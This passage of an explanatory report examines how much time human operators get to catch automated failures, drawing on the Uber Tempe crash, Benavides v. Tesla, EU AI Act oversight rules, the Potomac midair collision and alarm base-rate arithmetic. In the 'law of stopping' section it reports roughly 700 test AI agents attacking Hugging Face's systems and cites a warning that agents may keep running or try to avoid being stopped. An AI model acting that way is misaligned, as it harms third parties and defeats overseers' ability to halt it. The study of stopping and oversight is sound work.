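Investigators, prosecutors and juries reconstruct what the operator could see and do, and compare it with what the job or the law required. They rarely use formulas to divide responsibility. When the operator had only seconds, their judgment often depends on whether they count from the alarm or from the moment an attentive person would have noticed the danger.

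### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system, and the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera in the cabin.

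| Time before impact | Automated driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | Detects Herzberg, classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2–2.5 s | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle"; predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Predicts a collision; holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
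| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages as Vasquez takes the wheel | Steers left, at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore treated her as standing still or as travelling with the traffic in the next lane.

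The one-second delay, which Uber called "action suppression", was the precaution against false alarms mentioned earlier. It began whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. During that second, the system could check whether the danger was real, and the operator could take over. Afterwards, the system braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits. If it couldn't, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

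The cabin video shows that Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds continuously. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Streaming service records show that her account was playing a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but it recorded no input from her at that time. Her lawyers later said that she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat (Newsday, 2023). The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her.

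### After the alert, and before it

Once the alert sounded, nobody could have prevented the crash. The car was travelling at 40.5 mph and was less than four metres from Herzberg. Police tests showed that it could brake at no more than about 9 metres per second squared on that road, so it needed about 18 metres to stop. Vasquez took the wheel 0.18 seconds after the alert, so fast that she was probably reacting to what she had seen when she looked up rather than to the alert.

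An alert at the start of the one-second delay would hardly have helped her brake in time to avoid the collision. The car then had about 22 metres left and needed about 21 to stop, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. That would have left her less than a tenth of a second to notice the alert, understand it and press the pedal. A quick response could still have reduced the impact speed.

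An attentive operator would have had a much better chance before the alert. The NTSB did not assume that such an operator would have seen Herzberg as soon as the system first detected her, because the car was coming out of a bend, where drivers mostly look along their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from Herzberg, and she would then have been in a driver's normal field of view. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and would "likely" have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

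Their estimate seems slightly too strict. They apparently subtracted the two seconds the car needs to stop from the time to impact, but a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at full speed in that time. A calculation based on distance leaves about 2.6 seconds to start braking from the end of the bend, or a little over four from the first detection, assuming the brakes reach full force immediately.

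These times are close to the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in the large review of driving studies described earlier. Many drivers in those studies had been doing something else, so a person already watching the road should usually be faster. But the drivers in the studies were responding to a signal to take over, which the operator in Tempe did not have. An operator who saw Herzberg would first have had to judge that the car was not going to slow down for her. Uber also expected operators to intervene in an emergency only when a collision was imminent, so waiting to be sure would have used up some of the few seconds available.

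It is also uncertain how well an operator could have seen Herzberg. In a police test at the same time of night, an officer driving the car at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothing from 194 metres away, but the driver was expecting to see someone. In the car's video, Herzberg appears only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site found it much brighter than the video suggests. Sheila Polk, a prosecutor who reviewed the case, also thought the video was probably misleading and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", and when (Polk, 2019).

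On this evidence, Vasquez could not have prevented the death after the alert, but an attentive operator probably could have prevented it earlier.

### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of protection against *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it usually works. It also cited Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

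Several findings against Uber concern decisions made months before the crash. The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with its own system on. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes engaged 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 versions and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real car might have done worse.

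Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one about five months earlier. The second person had recorded unusual events on a laptop. After the change, the driver recorded them on a tablet, which meant occasionally looking away from the road. The company could review the cabin videos but rarely did. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it still caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Uber therefore had evidence that operators did not always watch the road, but its emergency plan depended on them doing so.

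Polk's office in a neighbouring county reviewed the case because the local prosecutors had previously worked with Uber. In March 2019 it found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Polk's letter gives no reasons for the decision. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme soon after the crash.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", according to Newsday. Her lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car.

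The change of charge matters because the two offenses require different proof. For negligent homicide, prosecutors would have had to prove that Vasquez's negligence caused the death, which meant persuading a jury that an attentive operator would have prevented it. In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, even if nobody is hurt. Because of the plea, no jury decided whether two to four seconds would have been enough time to prevent the death.

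### Last clear chance

Civil courts have long had rules for deciding who pays when one person's carelessness comes before another's. In the nineteenth century, English and American courts generally gave nothing to injured people whose own carelessness contributed to the accident. *Davies v Mann*, an English case from 1842, softened this rule. A man left his donkey on a road with its front legs tied, and a wagon going too fast ran it over. He could still recover his loss because the driver could have avoided the donkey by taking proper care.

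This became known as the doctrine of *last clear chance*. A careless victim could win if the defendant had a later opportunity to prevent the harm and negligently missed it. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential American summary of the law from 1965, required that the opportunity still exist just before the harm. If the victim could no longer escape, it was enough that a defendant paying proper attention would have noticed the danger. If the victim could have escaped but was not looking, the defendant had to know about the victim's situation.

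Under these rules, the Tempe case would have depended on fractions of a second. If Vasquez had been paying attention, she would have seen Herzberg in time to stop, but at that point Herzberg could probably still have stepped out of the way. Once Herzberg could no longer escape, Vasquez probably couldn't have stopped either. A strict court might have found that neither of them had the last clear chance.

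*British Columbia Electric Railway v Loach* dealt with a defendant whose earlier negligence had taken away the chance to prevent the harm. Benjamin Sands was riding in a cart that went onto a level crossing without anyone keeping a proper lookout. The driver of an approaching electric railcar saw the cart and braked. A good brake would have let the driver stop in time, but the company had sent the railcar out with a defective one, and the railcar hit the cart and killed Sands.

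The company argued that Sands's carelessness had continued until the collision, while its own mistake had ended before the journey began. The Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for Canada, rejected this in 1915. It reasoned that the company would have been liable if the brake had been good and the driver had negligently failed to use it, so it would be strange to excuse the company because it had made stopping impossible in advance. The court called this "self-created incapacity", a phrase it took from a Canadian judge.

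The railcar driver did everything he could after seeing the danger, so the fault lay with the company that had taken away his chance to stop. This reasoning resembles the philosophical idea of tracing, but it concerns the company's legal liability, so it doesn't require proof that the driver was to blame. It can also apply to more than one party. Uber made a stop less likely by switching off the Volvo's emergency braking, and Vasquez did so by looking away. Each could point to the other's earlier choice, but that wouldn't excuse their own.

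Many American courts did not follow *Loach* and continued to require that the defendant still had a chance to prevent the harm at the time. Most US states, like England, have since replaced the all-or-nothing rule with *comparative fault*, under which a court divides responsibility by percentage. A victim's carelessness reduces the damages, and there is less need to identify who had the last chance. Time still matters, because a jury may reasonably assign a larger share of responsibility to someone who ignored a danger for ten seconds than to someone who had half a second to respond.

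### Sudden emergency

Under the *sudden emergency* doctrine, courts compare people who had to act before they could think with a reasonable person facing the same emergency, not with someone who had time to weigh the options. In *Cordas v Peerless Transportation*, a New York case from 1941, an armed robber got into a taxi and the driver jumped out while it was moving. The taxi injured a mother and her two children. The court found that the driver was not negligent, given the threat to his life.

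The sudden emergency doctrine does not excuse earlier carelessness that created the emergency. It could protect Vasquez from criticism for steering before she braked, but not for looking away beforehand. It is more useful to operators who did nothing to cause the problem, such as the 737 MAX crews when a faulty sensor set off several alerts at once. Courts in some states no longer give juries a separate instruction on sudden emergencies, because the ordinary standard of reasonable care already takes the circumstances into account.

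### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury had to compare the fault of an inattentive driver with that of the company that built the automation. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured.

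The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) lists the undisputed facts. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked vehicle, but gave no audible warning and did not apply its emergency brakes. McGee had pressed the accelerator to go faster than Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. The parties disputed whether this had disabled the emergency braking.

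According to one note in the order, Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the crash. According to another, McGee's last alert came about 66 seconds before the crash. Even if the later alert appeared, it was of little use to someone looking at the floor. At 62 mph, the car covered about 46 metres in 1.65 seconds. If it could brake as hard as the Uber car, it needed about 43 metres to stop, so McGee would have had about a tenth of a second to react.

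McGee had far longer before that. He agreed that he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been watching. At his speed, that gave him about nine seconds to start braking. He also accepted that watching for stop signs was his job.

The victims' lawyers therefore relied on what Tesla had done earlier. Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to use Autopilot's steering only on highways and similar roads, but the car let McGee use it on an ordinary country road. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often got around them by stopping, shifting into park and driving off again. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access to Autopilot.

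Tesla asked the judge to end the case before trial, but she let the claims about the car's design and Tesla's warnings go ahead (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). McGee's admission that he had driven unsafely did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who was not a defendant, 67%. Tesla owed $243 million, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). About $43 million was compensation and $200 million was *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant and deter others.

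The 33% is a judgement about fault, not an estimate of the probability that a better car would have prevented the crash. Jurors might have had different failures in mind, such as the missing warning or the failure to restrict McGee's use. But the verdict shows that a jury can hold a manufacturer partly responsible even when the driver admits that he could have prevented the crash by paying attention.

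In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing the company when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Benavides's estate and Angulo reply that the jury heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still asking the appeals court to overturn the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

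### Is the operator there to take the blame?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a pattern in cases like these, in which a person takes the blame for an automated system they had limited control over. Elish calls that person a *moral crumple zone* because, while a car's crumple zone protects the people inside, this one protects the system at the operator's expense. Elish also says operators tend to become "liability sponges", who take on legal responsibility that would otherwise be hard to assign.

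One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, and the operators inferred from another reading that there was too much water. While several alarms were going off, they shut down pumps that had started automatically, and part of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error in their headlines. A presidential commission found problems throughout the system, but also wrote that human failures had turned a minor incident into a major accident. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made things worse, but she objects that the focus on them hid the decisions of the people who designed the control room, saved money on maintenance and regulated the plant.

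The outcome in Tempe partly fits this description. Investigators criticised Uber at length, but Vasquez was the only person convicted. A company that can expect the operator to take the blame has less reason to pay for a second operator or a better alarm.

The opposing view is that an operator can be negligent before any alarm sounds. Vasquez had taken a paid job watching the road. She had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered jaywalking pedestrians, and Uber banned phone use while driving. She had real control, since touching the brake or the steering wheel would have disengaged the automation at once. Elish's concept is about people with limited control, and it fits Vasquez's position after the alert much better than her position five seconds earlier.

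However, a duty of attention is only fair if people can fulfil it. According to the NTSB, research consistently shows that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, and that they miss more when failures are rare. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Even a conscientious operator would sometimes have glanced at the tablet, and a two-second glance at the wrong moment might have made them react too late as well. It would be hard to call that glance negligent when the company had assigned the task.

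Repeatedly watching a show is different from the lapses of attention everyone has. The NTSB calls Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but a common failing can still be a choice. How common it is matters more in judging Uber, because an employer that can foresee its operators becoming distracted has a stronger duty to check on them and provide another safeguard. It has that duty even if the operator is also negligent. Watching television at the wheel is still unacceptable when the employer has been negligent.

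### What the EU requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot when it behaves abnormally;
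- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces;
- interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Another article requires organisations that use such systems to give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

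These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. The Act largely leaves cars to separate vehicle rules.

Article 14 sets no minimum response time. A court might accept the argument that oversight is not "effective" if the person has no time to act, but the article provides no way to measure that. The Uber test car would have met a requirement for a stop control, since Vasquez could disengage the automation by braking, steering, accelerating or pressing a red knob. However, the car's alert came too late for any of these to prevent the crash.

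Awareness of automation bias has similar limits. Uber trained its operators on the system's limitations and told them to keep their hands and feet close to the controls, but supervisors rarely checked whether they did. A company could likewise warn its staff about automation bias and still leave one person to watch a nearly perfect system for hours.

### A separate law of stopping

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that rules like Article 14 mostly do not specify who may stop a system, when they may stop it, what counts as a safe state, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Perez also argues that research on human oversight has studied people's roles in automated decisions without treating the stop itself as something the law must design. Perez proposes that the law settle what can technically be interrupted, who has the authority to interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing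 so, and whose knowledge counts.

People may not press a stop button even when it works and they have enough time. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. The stop button was marked and visible, and anyone was allowed to use it, but passengers went by for more than twenty minutes without pressing it before a transit employee stopped the escalator. McCluskey died ten days later.

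With AI agents, the person who notices the danger may be unable to stop them. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's security team detected and blocked the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could protect its own systems but could not have switched off the agents. Perez warns that such a system may keep running elsewhere after being stopped in one place, and that it may try to avoid being stopped.

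Perez also tried to measure how often people stop harmful AI. Two language models from different companies classified about 1,400 reported incidents under rules fixed in advance. They found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after filtering. Where a stop would have been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and AI agents.

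The 80% figure is probably too high for AI failures in general, because if someone stops a system before it does damage, there may be no incident to report. It is also hard to judge from a short description whether a stop was possible. Even with a full set of recordings, there was a dispute over two seconds of visibility in Tempe. The difference between types of harm is more useful than the 80% figure, because it suggests that giving people more authority would do little if they have no technical means of stopping an AI agent.

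The legal survey in the same paper covers forty AI governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may start again. Perez proposes a duty to maintain a working stop at every point where someone could halt an agent, emergency powers to order a halt at the level of computing infrastructure, and access to evidence for regulators and independent evaluators. Perez also proposes backup arrangements that do not depend on AI, because some stops will still fail.

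Clear authority could have helped Knight Capital's engineers, but it could not have helped Vasquez after the alert, because she already had full authority to brake. A duty to maintain a working stop would therefore also need to specify how much time the operator gets to use it.

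## Would an earlier warning or a different design have given the operator a chance?

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on board died. An alarm had started in the control tower 26 seconds before the collision, and another had sounded in the jet's cockpit about 19 seconds before it. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reconstructs both alarms and simulates the alarms that newer equipment would have produced. Its timings help show when a few more seconds of warning would have been useful.

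### The last two minutes

The jet was approaching from the south. The controller had asked its crew to land on a different runway to make room for departures, and the path to that runway crossed a helicopter route along the river. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew where the jet was and which runway it was heading for. Poor reception cut out the word "circling", which would have made it clearer that the jet would turn. The jet was then 12 kilometres away, one of five aircraft approaching in the dark. The instructor pilot in the helicopter reported seeing the jet and asked to keep clear of it by eye, which is called *visual separation*. According to the NTSB, the instructor pilot was probably looking at another aircraft.

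| Time before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 s | A conflict alert starts in the tower |
| 20 s | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they can see the jet |
| 19 s | The jet's collision avoidance system announces "Traffic, traffic" |
| 17 s | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet |
| 15 s | The helicopter crew report an aircraft in sight and again ask for visual separation |
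| 1 s | The jet's pilots pull up |

The helicopter crew missed most of the instruction to pass behind the jet because one of them pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking. The recordings suggest they never realised a collision was coming.

Other equipment would have warned the jet's crew earlier. The NTSB simulated a cockpit display that uses the positions other aircraft broadcast and radar data relayed from the ground. It would have given alerts 59 and 35 seconds before the collision, both with the helicopter's direction, relative height and distance. But nobody had approved such a display for that type of jet, so the crew could not have had one.

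The helicopter pilots had tablets with a similar app, which could have sounded an alert 48 seconds before the collision. But their helmets could not receive sound from the tablets, and the helicopter was too noisy for them to hear it directly. Army pilots also did not usually watch their tablets while flying low along these routes, so even an earlier alert would probably have gone unnoticed.

### Twelve and a half seconds

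The FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), a guide for pilots, estimates how long a pilot needs to avoid another aircraft once it is in view.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| See an object | 0.1 s |
| Recognise it as an aircraft | 1.0 s |
| Realise that it is on a collision course | 5.0 s |
| Decide whether to turn left or right | 4.0 s |
| Move the controls | 0.4 s |
| Aircraft starts to respond | 2.0 s |
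| Total | 12.5 s |

The required time, which covers only the pilot's part, is 10.5 seconds. Pilots spend nine of those seconds judging whether the aircraft will collide and choosing a direction. Interface latency adds another two seconds. The figures come from a US Navy safety centre and are cited in a Canadian accident report. They describe typical pilots, so many would take longer. They leave out the time a pilot needs to find the other aircraft and the time the pilot's own aircraft needs to move clear once it starts to turn.

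The next table subtracts the 12.5 seconds from each warning near Washington. The remaining time has to cover the search and the manoeuvre, as well as the controller's response and the radio message in the case of the tower's alert.

| Warning or event | Before collision | Left after 12.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated display in the jet, first alert | 59 s | 46.5 s |
| Helicopter tablet, if the crew could have heard it | 48 s | 35.5 s |
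| Simulated display in the jet, second alert | 35 s | 22.5 s |
| Conflict alert in the tower | 26 s | 13.5 s |
| Traffic advisory in the jet | 19 s | 6.5 s |
| City lights no longer behind the helicopter | 10 s | −2.5 s |

The jet's system, TCAS II, worked as designed. At low altitude it issues a traffic advisory when the other aircraft is about 20 seconds from its closest approach. The FAA estimates that this leaves about seven seconds to look at the display, find the other aircraft and avoid it.

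The jet's pilots had little chance of doing this. The captain was turning the jet by hand to line it up with the runway, and the first officer had to check the approach and watch another aircraft taking off. From the cockpit, the helicopter's lights blended into the city's lights until about ten seconds before the collision. Even a pilot who spotted it then would have been about 2.5 seconds too late. The airline also told its crews not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The advisory therefore did not give them a feasible way to avoid the collision.

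The alert at 59 seconds would have given the crew far more time, but the helicopter would still have been hard to see. In older flight trials cited by the NTSB, traffic alerts made a pilot's search eight times as effective, but it's unclear from those trials how well a search would work against city lights. The main benefit might have been time to do something other than look, such as ask the controller about the helicopter or abandon the landing.

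### Could the controller have prevented it?

The controller spoke to the helicopter about six seconds after the conflict alert began, and he spent part of that time finishing an exchange with another helicopter. This was quick compared with the results of a study the NTSB cites, in which experienced tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to notice various abnormal events. But his question, whether the crew could see the jet, did not include the jet's location or an instruction.

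FAA rules call for a *safety alert* when a controller sees two aircraft dangerously close together. The controller gives the position of the other aircraft and, if possible, an instruction ending in "immediately", such as to turn left and climb. The NTSB concluded that a standard safety alert to either crew could have let that crew avert the collision.

It gives no timings for this, but a rough calculation makes the finding plausible. Suppose the controller had begun a safety alert to the jet 20 seconds before the collision and taken five seconds to say it. If the pilots had obeyed within another five, the jet would have had ten seconds to move away. They could have responded that fast because the controller would already have made the judgement and the decision, which take up nine of the FAA's 12.5 seconds. The blocked radio message would not have mattered, since the interference affected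 only the helicopter.

The controller was in a poor position to work this out. He was covering two positions, one for helicopters and one for aeroplanes. His traffic rose to 12 aircraft about 90 seconds before the collision, and he and the pilots exchanged 29 transmissions in the last two minutes. He had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes earlier, when he had 10 aircraft. The NTSB notes that asking a crew a question takes less mental effort than composing a safety alert. It found that combining the positions had harmed his performance, that they should have been separate at the time, and that the tower had enough staff to separate them.

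He also had reason to think the problem was under control, because the helicopter crew had twice said they could see the traffic. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, Wilson (2026) explains that visual separation had worked so often that controllers had come to expect it to work, which made it harder to notice when it failed.

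The alert did little to correct this expectation. Any of three calculations can set off a conflict alert, but the sound and flashing letters are the same for all three and do not show how serious the conflict is. Conflict alerts were also common at the airport. The tower's records show five in the 18 minutes before the collision, or nearly 17 an hour. That is above the ISA engineers' limit of 12 an hour, although 18 minutes is a short period to compare with an average.

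A controller with fewer aircraft to watch could therefore probably have issued a safety alert. The case that this controller should have issued one is weaker, and much of it depends on the supervisor's earlier decision to leave the two jobs combined.

### Why alarms do not simply sound earlier

Most situations that could become dangerous do not. Between October 2021 and December 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month. None of these roughly 15,000 encounters ended in a collision. An alarm a minute before each one would have interrupted pilots and controllers more than a dozen times a day, usually about a problem that someone was already handling.

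Controllers often act before existing systems alert them. A 2007 study of 607 conflict alerts, which the NTSB discusses, found that when controllers acted, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. At control centres near airports, controllers did not respond to 44% of alerts, and none of these led to an operational error. The NTSB puts the share of nuisance alerts at 81–87%. Some of these are correct by the software's rules but still give the controller no useful information.

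A high share of nuisance alarms can come from a detector that is rarely wrong, because danger is rare. Suppose that one case in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the alarm sounds in 99% of dangerous cases and 1% of safe ones (its false alarm rate). The share of alarms that are real is then:

real alarms ÷ all alarms = (0.001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 9%

The table gives the same calculation for 100,000 cases, of which 100 are dangerous.

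| False alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

An earlier alarm is usually false more often, because the software has to predict further ahead and people have had less time to solve the problem themselves before it sounds. If the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 5%, the operator receives about five times as many alarms and only one in 51 is real. With danger this rare, 81–87% of a detector's alerts would be nuisance alerts even if its false alarm rate were only 0.4–0.7%.

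An alarm that is right only 9% of the time can still be worth answering, because danger is 90 times as likely as usual when it sounds. If responding always prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when the harm would be more than 11 times as bad as the disruption caused by responding. For the alarm that is right 2% of the time, the harm would have to be more than 51 times as bad. A glance at a gauge is easy to justify on this basis, but an emergency stop that shuts a factory for a day may not be. The calculation also assumes that people keep responding, and the hospital studies described earlier differ on how much unnecessary alarms slow them down.

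### The missing command

If the threat grows after a traffic advisory, TCAS II issues a *resolution advisory*, a command to climb, descend or level off that pilots must obey at once. The jet's crew never received one because the system blocks these commands below 900 feet during a descent, and the jet was at about 450 feet.

*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), another presentation to the board, describes this limit as a trade-off to reduce nuisance alerts. When engineers developed the system, aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger commands in jets coming in to land. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so the system could avoid many of these false commands, but the limits did not change.

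MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter for the NTSB with lower altitude limits for commands, running each version at least 100 times with different errors in the aircraft's measured positions. It counted a near collision whenever the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Allowing TCAS II to issue commands down to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 65%. With ACAS Xa, a newer system for airliners, the same limit reduced the risk by more than 90%. Fitting the helicopter with ACAS Xr, a version still in development, reduced it by more than 50% with no change to the jet.

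These results assume that pilots obey every initial command within five seconds, as they did in the simulation. The benefit would shrink if some took longer. Boeing similarly allowed only a few seconds for a response to MCAS, but the assumption is easier to justify here because a single spoken command is much clearer than several conflicting alerts.

The simulation also replayed only one encounter, which ended in a collision, so it can't show how many unnecessary commands lower limits would cause on ordinary approaches. A command to climb during an ordinary approach would usually mean abandoning the landing. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA study whether it can lower the limits safely.

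Better information can improve safety while reducing the number of alerts. In broader FAA studies, ACAS Xa increased safety by 20% and produced 65% fewer alerts. In this accident, it would have given the traffic advisory eight seconds earlier, but the jet would still have been too low for the system to issue a command.

### Warnings in stages

A designer can also use an early, mild warning, then a stricter one that calls for a definite response if the danger grows. The early warning gives the operator time to look, and a false one does little harm because it requires no drastic action. TCAS II works this way above its altitude limits, and the lane-keeping rule for cars similarly requires that requests to take over become more insistent.

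In the base-rate example, using two stages can raise the share of alarms that are real from 2% to 66%. Suppose the early warning has a 5% false alarm rate, so that 100,000 cases produce 99 real warnings and 4,995 false ones. If the strict warning then detects 99% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones, it sounds 148 times, and 98 of these alarms are real. Together, the two stages miss two of the 100 dangers. But this assumes that the two stages' errors are independent. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, the strict warning may repeat the early one's error.

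Some evidence suggests that separating urgent alarms from minor ones helps. In the simulated chemical plant, people handled the alarm flood better when alarms were prioritised. The evidence is thinner for conflict alerts. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make these alerts reflect the severity of the conflict, and Wilson expects this to reduce mental effort and speed up responses. An FAA manager told the inquiry that software improvements could add different colours or sounds. The investigators did not test such alerts on controllers.

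Staged warnings also introduce a new risk, because an operator may take the absence of the stronger warning as a sign of safety. When investigators asked five of the airline's pilots below what altitude the system stops giving commands, only one knew. A pilot who does not know the limit could reasonably conclude from the lack of a command that the other aircraft is not a serious threat. A display can show that commands are unavailable, but it helps only if the pilot notices it. The jet's system was designed to show "TA ONLY" in small yellow letters, during one of the busiest parts of the flight.

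### Moving the tank's alarm

The tank with the fast pump and the slow alarm and valve has the same basic problem as the jet. The liquid rises 2 cm per second and the equipment takes 15 seconds, so 92% of responses come too late.

Working backwards from an acceptable failure rate shows where the alarm should be. To restore the original tank's 60-second window and 8% failure rate, the alarm has to allow for the equipment's delay as well:

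alarm distance = rising speed × (response window + interface latency) = 2 × (60 + 15) = 150 cm

For a failure rate of 1%, the window has to be 96 seconds, because 99% of the operator's assumed response times are shorter than that. The alarm then has to sound at 2 × (96 + 15) = 222 cm.

| Change to the tank | Response window | Too late | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 s | 92% | Frequent spills |
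| Drills cut the median response from 30 s to 20 s | 15 s | 72% | Regular practice |
| Remove all interface latency | 30 s | 50% | New sensor and valve |
| Return to the slower pump | 45 s | 21% | Filling takes twice as long |
| Alarm at 150 cm | 60 s | 8% | Up to 90 cm of storage |
| Alarm at 222 cm | 96 s | 1% | Up to 162 cm of storage |
| Pump slows to 0.5 cm per second at 60 cm | 105 s | 0.6% | New controls; slow filling after a false alarm |

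An earlier alarm reduces the tank's usable storage because the normal fill level has to stay below the alarm level. If the owner lowers the alarm but keeps filling the tank to the old level, the alarm may sound at every normal fill, and the operator will learn to ignore it.

Even so, the move to 150 cm would be worth a considerable loss of trust. Operators respond in time to 8% of alarms at 60 cm and 92% at 150 cm, so they would have to ignore about 91% of the earlier alarms before the move stopped preventing more spills. The further move to 222 cm is harder to justify, because its benefit would disappear if it made operators ignore just 7% more alarms.

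The 222 cm figure also depends on how much operators' response times vary. With the narrower spread that the NRC suggests for control rooms, an alarm 145 cm below the rim would be enough for a 1% failure rate. With the widest spread that Chang mentions, the alarm would have to be nearly eight metres below the rim. If response times vary that much, an owner who wants very few spills should not rely on an earlier alarm alone.

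### Slowing the process down

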